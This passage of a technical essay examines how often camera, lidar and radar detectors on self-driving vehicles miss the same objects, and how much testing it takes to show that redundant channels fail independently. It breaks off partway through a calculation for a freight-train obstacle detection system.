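Engineers who build ensembles for competitions already account for this overlap. *Solution for UCF UrbanTwin LUMPI Track* (2026) describes an entry to a lidar detection contest that consists mostly of detectors with one architecture, DSVT, trained on different mixtures of synthetic data. The team considers their errors correlated because the models represent the scene in similar ways, and it found that combining all of them for every class mainly added duplicates and false alarms. It therefore added detectors of another design for cars and buses, and chose the combination for each class based on how well its detectors complemented one another.

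Anyone with two detectors and a labelled dataset could show how much that pair's errors overlap by publishing four counts: the objects both detect, those only the first detects, those only the second detects, and those both miss. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, of which both detectors missed 31.2%. However, one detector uses cameras and the other uses lidar, so the counts don't measure how much two detectors' errors overlap on the same image.

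## What a different kind of sensor adds and what it leaves in common

A second detector can produce different detections from the same image, but it cannot recover anything the camera failed to record. A lidar or radar takes its own measurements, so it may detect a pedestrian who left no usable trace in the image. How much safety this adds depends on how often the conditions that make one sensor fail also make the other fail.

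### How each sensor works and what defeats it

A camera records whatever light reaches it from the scene. Its detailed image makes it the best of the three sensors for telling a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't measure distance directly. Darkness, glare, fog and dirt on the lens make objects harder to distinguish from their background.

The usual type of lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points where the pulses hit something. Because a lidar supplies its own light, it works equally well in the dark. But rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses, dirt on the sensor's window blocks them, and a very dark surface may absorb so much light that no echo returns.

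Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog almost unaffected. It measures an object's distance and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast the object is approaching. Its main problem, according to *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), is low spatial resolution. People reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do, so a parked car can hide the echo of someone standing beside it. Walls and barriers can produce false targets by reflecting the waves along a second path.

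The three sensors record very different amounts of detail. The research car behind Boreas, a driving dataset, carries all three, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives their specifications. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, they imply:

| Sensor | Resolution | What the pedestrian covers | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2,448 pixels across 81 degrees | About 14 by 49 pixels | 10 |
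| Lidar | 0.2 degrees across, 0.1 degrees up | About 55 points | 10 |
| Radar | 0.9 degrees across | Less than one 0.8-metre cell | 4 |

### A pedestrian in front of headlights

Suppose a person wearing clothes about as dark as the road crosses it at night, with no street lighting, in front of an oncoming car. The headlights saturate the camera's pixels around the lamps, and light scattering inside the lens spreads a haze over the surrounding area. If the haze hides the person's outline, a second detector using the same camera also receives an image without it.

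Headlights barely affect the other two sensors. A lidar filters out most light that isn't at its own wavelength, and a radar doesn't respond to light at all. Either could still miss the pedestrian for reasons other than glare. Dark clothes may weaken the lidar's echo, although some fabrics that look black reflect infrared light well. The oncoming car returns a much stronger radar echo than the pedestrian, but the two differ in distance and speed, so the radar can usually separate them.

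In general, sensor diversity changes which inputs are hard, while algorithm diversity mostly changes what the system makes of the same evidence. To see the effect on shared misses, suppose that three detectors have these miss rates:

| Conditions | Share of pedestrians | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Night with glare | 10% | 30% | 1% | 4% |
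| Thick fog | 5% | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 5.35% | 2.45% | 4% |

If misses are independent within each set of conditions, pairing the camera detector with different partners gives:

| Partner for the camera detector | Both miss | Product of miss rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, equally good camera detector | 1.36% | 0.29% | 4.7 |
| Lidar | 0.49% | 0.13% | 3.7 |
| Radar | 0.21% | 0.21% | 1.0 |

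Replacing the second camera detector with lidar removes nearly two-thirds of the shared misses, and over 90% of those that remain happen in fog. Radar is the best sensor to pair with the camera in this example, even though it misses more pedestrians than lidar overall, because neither glare nor fog makes it worse. Real radars also work better in some conditions than others, so the ratio of exactly 1 is an artifact of the example. An engineer choosing a second sensor should still consider when it fails as well as how often.

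### Why a second camera adds less

A second camera of the same type still helps if the first one breaks or gets mud on its lens, but it does little about glare because it depends on the same light. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres away, the headlights are 60 metres away, and the second camera is 30 cm to the side of the first. With cameras like the one on the Boreas car, the headlights shift by about 7 pixels relative to the pedestrian, who is 24 pixels wide, so the glare still covers most of the pedestrian. This fits the correlation of about 0.75 between Nagao and Machida's shifted cameras.

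A thermal camera would be a better second sensor. Although it is also a camera, it records the heat that a body gives off, so headlights and dark clothes don't matter much.

### Causes that affect several sensors

Heavy weather, a bad clock or a parked van can affect sensors that work on completely different principles. Possenti and colleagues, whose fault taxonomy appeared in November 2026, classify sensor faults by their origin:

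| Origin | Example | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, ageing laser, failed antenna element | Usually one |
| Environment | Rain, snow, airborne dust, dirt on the housing | All three |
| Environment | Fog | Camera and lidar |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a sensor's mounting | Any, and the alignment between them |
| Software | Wrong timestamps, lost data, crashed driver | All three |
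| Several faults together | Shifted mounting combined with fog | Camera and lidar |

Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated environmental conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. They warn that this assumption can fail for software faults, calibration faults and combinations of faults. Judging by their own list, heavy rain and snow may also belong among these exceptions, because they can impair all three sensors.

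Fog impairs both cameras and lidars because it scatters the light they rely on. If σ measures how strongly fog scatters light, a fraction e^(−σr) of the light remains after r metres. A lidar pulse travels both ways, so its echo falls to e^(−2σr) of its strength in clear air. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, which is 3.912/σ. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 14% of their contrast in the camera image, and the lidar echo falls to 2% of its clear-air strength. Possenti and colleagues use these formulas to grade simulated fog, not to predict a lidar's range, which also depends on the laser and the target.

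Radar handles fog well, but a van parked at the kerb blocks cameras, lidar and radar, apart from an occasional radar echo that travels underneath it. Using a different type of sensor usually doesn't help here, but moving the sensor can. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* tested three camera and three lidar detectors on nuScenes, and all six did better when more of the object was visible.

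Calibration and timing faults can spoil the combined result even when every sensor appears healthy. If a lidar's mounting turns by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 cm from the true position. A voter may then treat the camera and lidar detections as two different objects. An "all" rule would reject both, and an "any" rule might report that a pedestrian in the road is on the pavement. Delays have similar effects. Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection software can delay data by up to eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds for the Boreas camera and lidar and two seconds for the radar. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds and 28 metres in two seconds.

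A failure in a shared power supply or computer can disable every sensor at once. Shared training data is a weakness that is harder to notice. Labellers often mark objects in the lidar point cloud, and software then projects the boxes onto the camera images. If a pedestrian returned too few lidar points for the labeller to notice, the camera detector is trained to treat that person as background. Tests can omit the same people. The nuScenes benchmark excludes objects with no lidar or radar points, so its scores don't count missed pedestrians whom neither sensor registered.

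Possenti and colleagues provide 94 simulated faults that engineers could use to test some of these common causes. The software handles each sensor's data separately, so the engineer has to schedule the same rain or delay for every sensor. The severity levels are also not calibrated against physical measurements, so "severe" rain for the camera need not match "severe" rain for the radar. The simulations can show what happens if several sensors degrade together, but not how often that will happen.

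### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Two sensors are fully redundant only for tasks that each can do alone. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* credits Cassel and colleagues with the idea of incomplete redundancy, in which each sensor preserves only part of the information the vehicle needs. A radar may confirm that something is 40 metres ahead without showing whether it is a person or a metal plate. The number of available channels therefore depends on the task:

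| Task | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an obstacle | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less reliably if it is stationary |
| Recognise it as a pedestrian | Yes | Often, if close enough | Less reliably |
| Measure its distance | Only by estimation | Yes | Yes |
| Read a traffic light's colour | Yes | No | No |

If glare hides a red light, neither lidar nor radar can replace the missing information. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (Eising, Horgan and Yogamani, 2021) gives a similar example from parking, where radar and ultrasonic sensors can find a space only from the objects around it, while cameras can also follow the painted lines.

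Incomplete redundancy can turn an apparent "any" rule into an "all" rule. Bridges, signs and drain covers all return radar echoes, so a designer may let the car brake for a stationary echo only if the camera confirms an object there. The frequency shift measures only movement toward or away from the radar, so a person crossing the road ahead, who moves mostly sideways, can look much like a stationary object. In the headlight scene, the radar might detect the pedestrian, but the car would drive on if the camera did not confirm the detection. The radar is then not a separate channel for that pedestrian, because its detection alone cannot make the car brake.

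A formula for combining sensors can also look like a probability calculation without being one. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* gives each sensor a capability score q and combines two scores as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.98. This is the same as the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent detectors succeeds. But the paper describes it as an engineering rule that does not assume independence, and requires a separate model for sensors that degrade together.

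### One network fed by every sensor

Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023), in *Complementary object detection*, distinguish three ways to combine sensors. Early fusion combines the data before detection, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. Middle fusion combines features extracted from each sensor's data, and late fusion combines finished detections.

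Early fusion can find objects that separate channels would miss. Suppose the camera data are three times as likely with a pedestrian present as without one, and the radar data four times as likely. If the system reports a pedestrian only when this ratio is at least ten, neither sensor's evidence is enough alone. If the noise in the two sensors is unrelated, the ratios multiply to twelve, and a well-trained fused network could report the pedestrian.

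However, such a network is one channel, no matter how many sensors feed it. It has a single output, so there are no separate miss rates to multiply. One gap in its training can make it miss a pedestrian who was clear in the data from every sensor. It may also have learned to rely on a sensor that later fails, which is Weast's objection to putting all the data into one model of the surroundings. A designer can check for such reliance by blanking out the camera input and counting how many pedestrians the network still finds. A good result would show that the network tolerates the loss of a camera, but not that it contains two independent detectors.

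Late fusion doesn't guarantee separate channels. Boschmann and colleagues describe a design in which a camera detector selects regions and a lidar detector searches only those regions. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian, the lidar detector won't search the area where the pedestrian is.

### Measurements from real sensors

There are few published figures on how often real camera, lidar and radar channels miss the same object. The most direct are Cao and colleagues' counts for nuScenes, in which a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same 31.2% of objects. If the two had equal miss rates and failed independently, each would have to miss 56% of objects to produce that overlap. If each missed fewer, their misses overlapped more than chance predicts. Many of the shared misses may also be objects too distant or too well hidden for either detector, in which case the figure is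 a poor guide to nearby pedestrians.

Other studies suggest that different sensors have different hard cases, though they don't count shared misses. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, the camera detectors' success with pedestrians depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors' success depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. In Littlewood and Miller's model, such differences reduce the covariance between the two difficulty functions, while the shared trouble with hidden pedestrians increases it.

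*VaLID* (2024) found that lidar detectors outperformed camera detectors overall on KITTI, but that camera detectors found some objects that the lidar detector PV-RCNN missed. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows a scene in which a lidar-only model missed an adult and a construction worker, while a camera-lidar model detected both. These examples show that the sensors can complement each other, but not how often they do.

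Adding a second sensor can also raise a benchmark score without recovering objects that the first one missed. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) used camera images to check the boxes from a lidar detector. Lowering the scores of boxes that the images did not support raised mAP from 0.596 to 0.630. But the method only changes the scores of existing lidar boxes, so it cannot recover a pedestrian whom the lidar detector missed.

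By contrast, Boschmann and colleagues combined four detectors that used the same lidar. This improved average precision over the best single detector by 3.0 percentage points for cars but only 0.1 for pedestrians. They suggest that the method had trouble matching boxes for small objects, so the small gain for pedestrians doesn't prove that the four detectors missed the same ones.

Engineers have studied dependence between sensors more in calculations than in traffic. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a hypothetical system of three identical lidars or radars that decides by majority vote. Each sensor takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds and makes one dangerous error in ten million hours. If the errors were independent, the system's error rate would be 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹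 per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 between the errors raises that rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, roughly seven million times higher.

The factor is so large because a small correlation matters more when errors are rarer, and here a single measurement has only a 1.4 × 10⁻¹² chance of containing an error. The system would still make errors over 30,000 times less often than a single sensor, so redundancy remains valuable even though the error rate calculated by assuming independence is useless. The example is synthetic and deliberately leaves out complementary pairs, such as a camera that classifies objects and a radar that locates them.

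Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, expect only weak dependence between different kinds of sensor, because radar, cameras and lidar measure different things. They give no measurements to support this and call for research on the question. They also note that redundancy can vary over time, for example when darkness weakens a camera or dirt covers a lidar. Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of objects independently, but one is blind 20% of the time. Under the "any" rule, the average shared-miss rate is 21 in a million instead of one in a million, and nearly all the shared misses happen while that sensor is blind.

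Data from ordinary driving could help, but if all the sensors miss an object, there is no disagreement to count. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) estimated the reliability of sensors from Waymo's dataset by comparing the sensors' reports (*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*). Their estimates were close but not robust to changes in the settings. Berk and colleagues explain that such methods give correct answers only if the statistical model adequately represents the dependence between sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues also advise against assuming that networks are independent just because they use different sources of data.

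### Separate subsystems or cameras alone

Mobileye's case for separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems relies on the sensors having different weaknesses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars but cause different types of error. A camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report an object that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. If false reports were the lidar's only problem, the two sensors' misses would be nearly independent, but fog also weakens echoes from real objects, so the lidar can miss them too. The case is stronger because the second subsystem also includes radar, provided that the radar can report a pedestrian without confirmation from the lidar.

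A radar-lidar subsystem that drives the car alone, as Weast proposes, would need to get the state of traffic lights from another source. Multiplying the failure probabilities makes most sense for a narrower task that both subsystems can do, such as detecting other road users.

Tesla is the best-known company to favour cameras alone, and it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. A camera-only car has fewer kinds of sensor to align, synchronise and keep clean. Cameras also suit roads because, as Eising and colleagues point out, signs and markings are meant for human vision. The cost of lidar is a weaker argument for using cameras alone than it once was. *Automated and Connected Driving* reports that early lidars cost up to $75,000, but Waymo had developed one for 90% less by 2017.

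Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive and a supporter of camera-only driving, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the car must decide which sensor's data to use when they disagree. Disagreement is a problem under the "any" rule, where a camera that raises one false alarm per 1,000 km and a radar that raises ten can together raise eleven.

But removing the radar ends the disagreement without showing whether something was in the road. In the headlight scene, the radar's conflicting reading could be the only sign of the pedestrian. A camera-only car can reduce the danger with better cameras, brighter headlights or a lower speed at night, but its designers cannot use sensor diversity to support a safety claim. They have to show that the cameras are good enough alone.

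### Testing the multiplication

Weast squares a human driver's crash probability to get 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, then applies the same method to a design target. If the camera subsystem and the radar-lidar subsystem each fail once in 10,000 hours, the calculation gives a joint failure once in 100 million hours, ten times better than Weast's goal of one in ten million. Weast describes this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by the paper's figure of one human crash per 50,000 hours.

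The calculation is cautious in treating every sensing failure as a crash, but its treatment of time is harder to defend. Squaring an hourly probability counts two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same hour. Using probabilities per minute would give one joint failure in six billion hours, a rate 60 times lower, with no change to the car. The answer depends on how long each failure lasts. If a shifted sensor goes unnoticed for ten hours, a joint failure occurs if the other subsystem fails at any time in those ten hours.

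Bad conditions can also concentrate failures in the same hours, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Suppose half of each subsystem's failures fall in the same 1% of driving hours, perhaps during heavy snow. Each subsystem then has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in each of those hours.

The following table keeps each subsystem's failure rate at one in 10,000 hours and changes one assumption at a time:

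| Assumption | One joint failure in about |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, counted by the hour | 100 million hours |
| Independent failures that each last ten hours | 5 million hours |
| Half of all failures in the same 1% of hours | 4 million hours |
| 1% of failures from a cause that disables both | 1 million hours |

Only the first row meets Weast's goal. Even the last row is 100 times better than one subsystem alone, so the case for having both is strong. But to reach ten million hours, fewer than about one in 1,100 of each subsystem's failures can come from causes common to both. Those causes include heavy weather, shared clocks, power supplies and anything else that can disable both subsystems.

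## How much testing it takes to show that failures are independent

To show that two channels rarely fail together, an engineer could run them side by side and count how often both miss the same object. A good pair will probably produce a count of zero, so the engineer needs to know how much a count of zero proves.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial's result doesn't affect another's. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p therefore takes about

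n = 3/p

trials without a failure. The 95% describes the test: a system that fails with probability p or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A demand for 99% confidence raises the number to 4.6/p. The worked example in ISO 21448 uses only 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues, which takes 1.1/p.

To have a good chance of passing, a system must be much better than its target. A pair of channels that misses exactly one object in a million gets through three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, while a pair ten times better does so 74% of the time. The tester can allow one failure by planning for 4.7/p trials, where p is the target failure rate, but must decide this in advance. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after a failure, because that gives a bad system another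 chance to pass by luck. A pair exactly at the target rate has about an even chance of passing at least once in fourteen separate attempts.

### What independence would save

Suppose a pair under the "any" rule must miss no more than one object in a million. Testing the pair directly takes three million clean trials. If the channels fail independently, showing that each misses no more than one in a thousand is enough. Either of those two results could be wrong, so each gets half of the permitted 5% error, and ln 40 (about 3.7) replaces ln 20. Each channel then needs about 3,700 clean trials, roughly 800 times fewer than the pair.

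The same arithmetic applies to the figures that Mobileye advertises. Showing that a channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 37,000 hours of testing without a failure, and showing that a system fails no more than once in 100 million hours takes 300 million.

### Why testing for independence is circular

The saving depends on evidence of independence. To get that evidence from testing, an engineer needs joint trials, in which both channels face the same object. Suppose that each channel is already known to miss 0.1% of objects, and that the joint trials produce no shared miss. The zero-failure rule gives the worst shared-miss rate that could still be true, and the correlation formula converts it into the highest possible error correlation:

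| Joint trials without a shared miss | Shared-miss rate could still be | Multiple of the product | Correlation could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 0 |

Only the amount of testing in the last row rules out every harmful correlation. That much testing also shows directly that the pair meets its target, so the engineer doesn't need to multiply the two detectors' failure rates.

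Better channels don't reduce the number of joint trials needed, because that number depends on the target for the pair. If each channel missed one object in 10,000, the product would be one in 100 million, and the pair could share misses 100 times as often as that and still meet its target of one in a million. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relies on a relaxed condition of this kind, in which the joint failure probability is at most c times the product. But showing that c is at most 100 requires showing that the pair shares no more than one miss in a million, which again takes three million joint trials.

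Testing the second channel only on objects that the first channel missed does not help either. Showing that the second channel misses fewer than one in a thousand of those objects would take 3,000 of them, and if the first channel misses one object in a thousand, it would take three million objects to collect that many.

### From road deaths to camera frames

Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what this means for a self-driving car that has to be safer than human drivers. They started from German traffic in 2019, with about one death per 250 million kilometres, and converted the distance into camera frames that someone would have to label. Their most favourable assumptions give:

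| Step | Factor | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| One human-caused death per 250 million km, one frame per 10 metres | – | 25 billion |
| 95% confidence with no failures | 3 | 75 billion |
| Ten times safer than a human driver | 10 | 750 billion |
| Perception may cause at most half of the remaining risk | 2 | 1.5 trillion |

Their least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion frames. They then calculated how far two redundant channels would reduce the best-case figure, and how much data it would take to show that the channels' errors are nearly uncorrelated. The costs below use their lowest price for human labelling, about 0.78 euros per frame:

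| What the test has to show | Frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole perception system is safe enough | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Each channel is good enough, if the two are independent | 52 million | €40 million |
| Each channel is good enough, if their correlation is 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| The correlation is low enough to ignore | 1.4 trillion | €1.0 trillion |

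The last row comes from the statistical error in an estimated correlation. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. For the product to hold roughly, the correlation must be no larger than each channel's failure probability, which is √p_tol if the pair may fail with probability p_tol. The test therefore needs z/√N ≤ √p_tol, or

N ≥ z²/p_tol

where z depends on the confidence required. This has the same form as 3/p_tol, the number of trials for testing the pair directly.

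Gottschalk and colleagues give a range of 2.7 to 13.8 for z², which uses one-sided values, but their formula specifies two-sided values, which would be 3.8 and 15.1. One-sided values arguably suit the question better, since only a positive correlation makes the pair fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates. The approximation is also rough for such rare events, because a test of this size would contain only about three shared failures if the channels were independent, but neither problem affects the conclusion.

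Many of the other inputs are guesses, and Gottschalk and colleagues label several of them "ad hoc". They assume that frames 10 metres apart are practically separate trials and that testers must label every frame, even those that show an empty road. They decided against skipping uneventful frames because cars on autopilot have crashed in situations that a person would consider harmless. Basing the target on injuries instead of deaths would cut the amount of data needed by a factor of about 100.

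The figure of 52 million, like Weast's hourly calculation, depends on the unit chosen. Gottschalk and colleagues square the probability per kilometre, and squaring it per frame would give about five million. But any change to the tolerated failure probability changes the first and last rows of the table together, so showing that the correlation is negligible always takes about as much testing as the whole system would.

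Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that a strong neural network could do some of the labelling. This would be cheaper, but the network might miss the same pedestrians that the channels miss.

### Why finding no dependence proves little

A small test can easily make two channels look independent when they aren't. Suppose each channel misses 0.1% of objects and their error correlation is 0.05. They will share about 51 misses per million objects, compared with one if their failures were independent. In a test on 10,000 objects, each channel will miss about ten, and there is a 60% chance that they won't share any.

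The correlation measured in such a test would be about −0.001, and no standard statistical test would reject independence. But independent channels would be expected to share only 0.01 misses in 10,000 objects, so finding no shared misses is also consistent with substantial dependence. The true correlation could be as high as 0.30, as the earlier table of joint trials shows. Reporting the highest shared-miss rate that the data allow is therefore more useful than reporting that a test "found no significant dependence".

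Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the same point about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

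Experiments can refute independence but can't establish it for extremely reliable systems. An experimenter can observe joint failures only in programs that fail together fairly often, as some of Knight and Leveson's did. If those programs had failed independently, we could have inferred little about programs a million times more reliable.

Butler and Finelli also considered replacing independence with a formula that predicts joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Showing that the formula holds for extremely reliable systems would take even more testing than measuring one such system. They accept independence as reasonable for the physical breakdown of hardware in separate enclosures with separate power supplies, but they say that tests can't prove it there either, and the assumption rests on knowledge of what makes hardware fail.

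### When trials aren't separate

All these numbers assume that each trial is a fresh draw from the conditions in which the car will drive, which video frames are not. A pedestrian who stays in view for two seconds at 30 frames per second supplies 60 frames, so 3,700 clean frames could come from just 62 pedestrians. Counting pedestrians instead of frames raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.1% to about 6%. Spacing the frames 10 metres apart removes some of this repetition, but frames from the same drive can still share the same fog or low sun.

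A test can easily miss conditions that are rare and last a long time. Suppose that on one day in 100 a certain kind of winter light makes both channels unreliable. A test fleet that drives for 30 randomly chosen days has a 74% chance of never encountering that light, however many pedestrians it records. The fleet would have to drive on about 300 days to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

Retraining a detector also adds testing because, as Weast notes, a software update means restarting the validation. Updating one of two channels can change which objects both miss, even if it lowers that channel's own miss rate. If the channels were known to fail independently, the engineer could retest the new version alone on 3,700 objects. Without that knowledge, the earlier results for the pair no longer apply.

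Developers can avoid some of the driving by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. This works only while the sensors and their positions stay the same. A recording is also no longer a fair test of a detector once developers have used the detector's misses in it to make improvements. The recording must also include data from both channels. Mobileye tests parts of its perception system offline using data collected over billions of miles from customers' driver-assistance systems, but data from a car with only cameras cannot be used to test a camera and a lidar together.

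### Simulation, hard cases and near misses

Simulators can produce millions of encounters without any driving, but engineers who rely on them must assume that the channels fail together as often in the simulator as on the road. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors and surroundings too inaccurate to replace road tests. A simulator also contains only the common causes of failure that its developers thought to include.

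One variant estimates how often each type of traffic situation occurs per hour, simulates the car's response, and adds up the expected failures. It requires a complete list of situations. It also requires the results to change smoothly between the settings tested, so that passing at 40 and 50 km/h is evidence that the car would pass at 45. Betschinske and colleagues report that this smoothness does not hold in general.

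Testers can instead concentrate on hard cases. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear in conditions known to be hard, such as rain at night, and that all shared misses happen there. A shared-miss rate of one in 10,000 among those pedestrians is then one in a million overall, and testers can demonstrate it with 30,000 trials without a shared miss instead of three million. In importance sampling, the general form of this method, testers run hard cases more often than they occur and then weight each result to reflect how common the case really is.

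The tester has to know how common the hard conditions are, because if they affect 2% of pedestrians instead of 1%, the true rate could be twice the estimate. The larger assumption is that the channels share practically no misses on the other 99% of pedestrians. Checking that takes about three million ordinary trials, so the tester still needs a very large test. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used importance sampling to reduce road testing.

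Near misses happen more often than failures, so testers can try to estimate the failure rate by extrapolating from them. For each pedestrian, a tester could record the higher of the two channels' confidence scores. Suppose this score falls below 0.8 for one pedestrian in 1,000, below 0.7 for one in 10,000 and below 0.6 for one in 100,000. If a channel misses any pedestrian it scores below 0.5, extending the trend suggests that both channels miss one pedestrian in a million. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, supplies formulas for this kind of extrapolation. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Åsljung and colleagues that used the theory to estimate collision rates from ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured near misses.

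This method assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a pedestrian who gradually disappears into fog. The assumption fails for a frozen camera image or an object that neither detector was trained to find, because the score can be zero without any near misses beforehand.

Software engineers have also tried to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from how much it improves as they remove faults. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

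### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods let an engineer combine test results with other evidence. The engineer assigns probabilities to different failure rates before testing, called the prior, and updates them using the test results. This gives the probability that the system meets its target. People often misread the 95% in the zero-failure rule as this probability. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, this probability depends heavily on the prior.

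Even a prior meant to be neutral can change how much testing is required. If every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the answer is the same 3/p as before. Betschinske and colleagues point out that Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on very low rates and so requires less testing. The requirement falls to about 1.9/p, a reduction of over a third without any new evidence about the system.

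Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking for less. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the shared-miss rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive formulas for classifiers in self-driving cars. For n trials without a failure, their result is in effect

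confidence that the rate is at most b = a e^(−nε) / (a e^(−nε) + (1 − a) e^(−nb))

where a is the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability a on a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still counts as good, and the rest on a rate just above b, which is the hardest bad rate to detect.

Suppose the claim is that a pair shares no more than one miss per million objects, and the engineer has some initial confidence that the true rate is no more than one in ten million. The number of clean joint trials needed to become 95% sure of the claim is:

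| Initial confidence in one in ten million | Clean joint trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With an initial confidence of 50%, the method requires no less testing than the zero-failure rule. At 90% it requires nearly three-quarters less, but the engineer must then justify being 90% sure that shared misses are ten times rarer than the target. That confidence has to come from evidence other than joint testing, such as an analysis of what could make both channels fail.

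If the engineer's evidence leaves open the possibility that a good system practically never fails in a certain way, one such failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Salako and Muhammad show that confidence can recover if the engineer can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure. In their example, recovering from one failure after about 900 billion clean trials takes about ten trillion more. An engineer whose records don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms would calculate roughly a thousandth of that, a dangerous underestimate.

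The usual Bayesian calculation also assumes that trials are independent of one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic, and shows how to include doubt about it. Salako and Muhammad do the same for their classifier. In their example, with any such doubt, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can also happen when a bad system stays in easy conditions, and more trials in those conditions can't rule that out.

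## A published independence claim: obstacle detection for freight trains

If joint testing takes millions of obstacles, developers need other evidence that channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose comparing the pixels that each detector relied on, instead of counting the objects that both missed. In their unusually explicit case for driverless freight trains, they make independence a requirement, offer a test for it, and then multiply six miss rates together.

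### Six channels on one train

The train has no staff on board and runs at up to 120 km/h on ordinary, unfenced lines. Gleirscher and colleagues set this speed limit because they found no reliable failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains. Signalling already keeps other trains out of the way, so the detectors have to find obstacles such as people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings.

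The detection system has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, in which programmers write the rules for recognising an obstacle. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the channels don't communicate with each other. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both channels report one but at different distances, the module uses the shorter distance. It also signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

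A second voter compares the three modules and brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, which makes this an "any" rule, although the paper's name for it, "three-out-of-three", sounds like the "all" rule.

The drawback is false alarms. If each channel processed ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one image per million, six channels would stop the train about once every five hours, unless the voter required several reports in a row.

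### From 4% to one failure in three billion hours

The calculation has four steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed | 4% |
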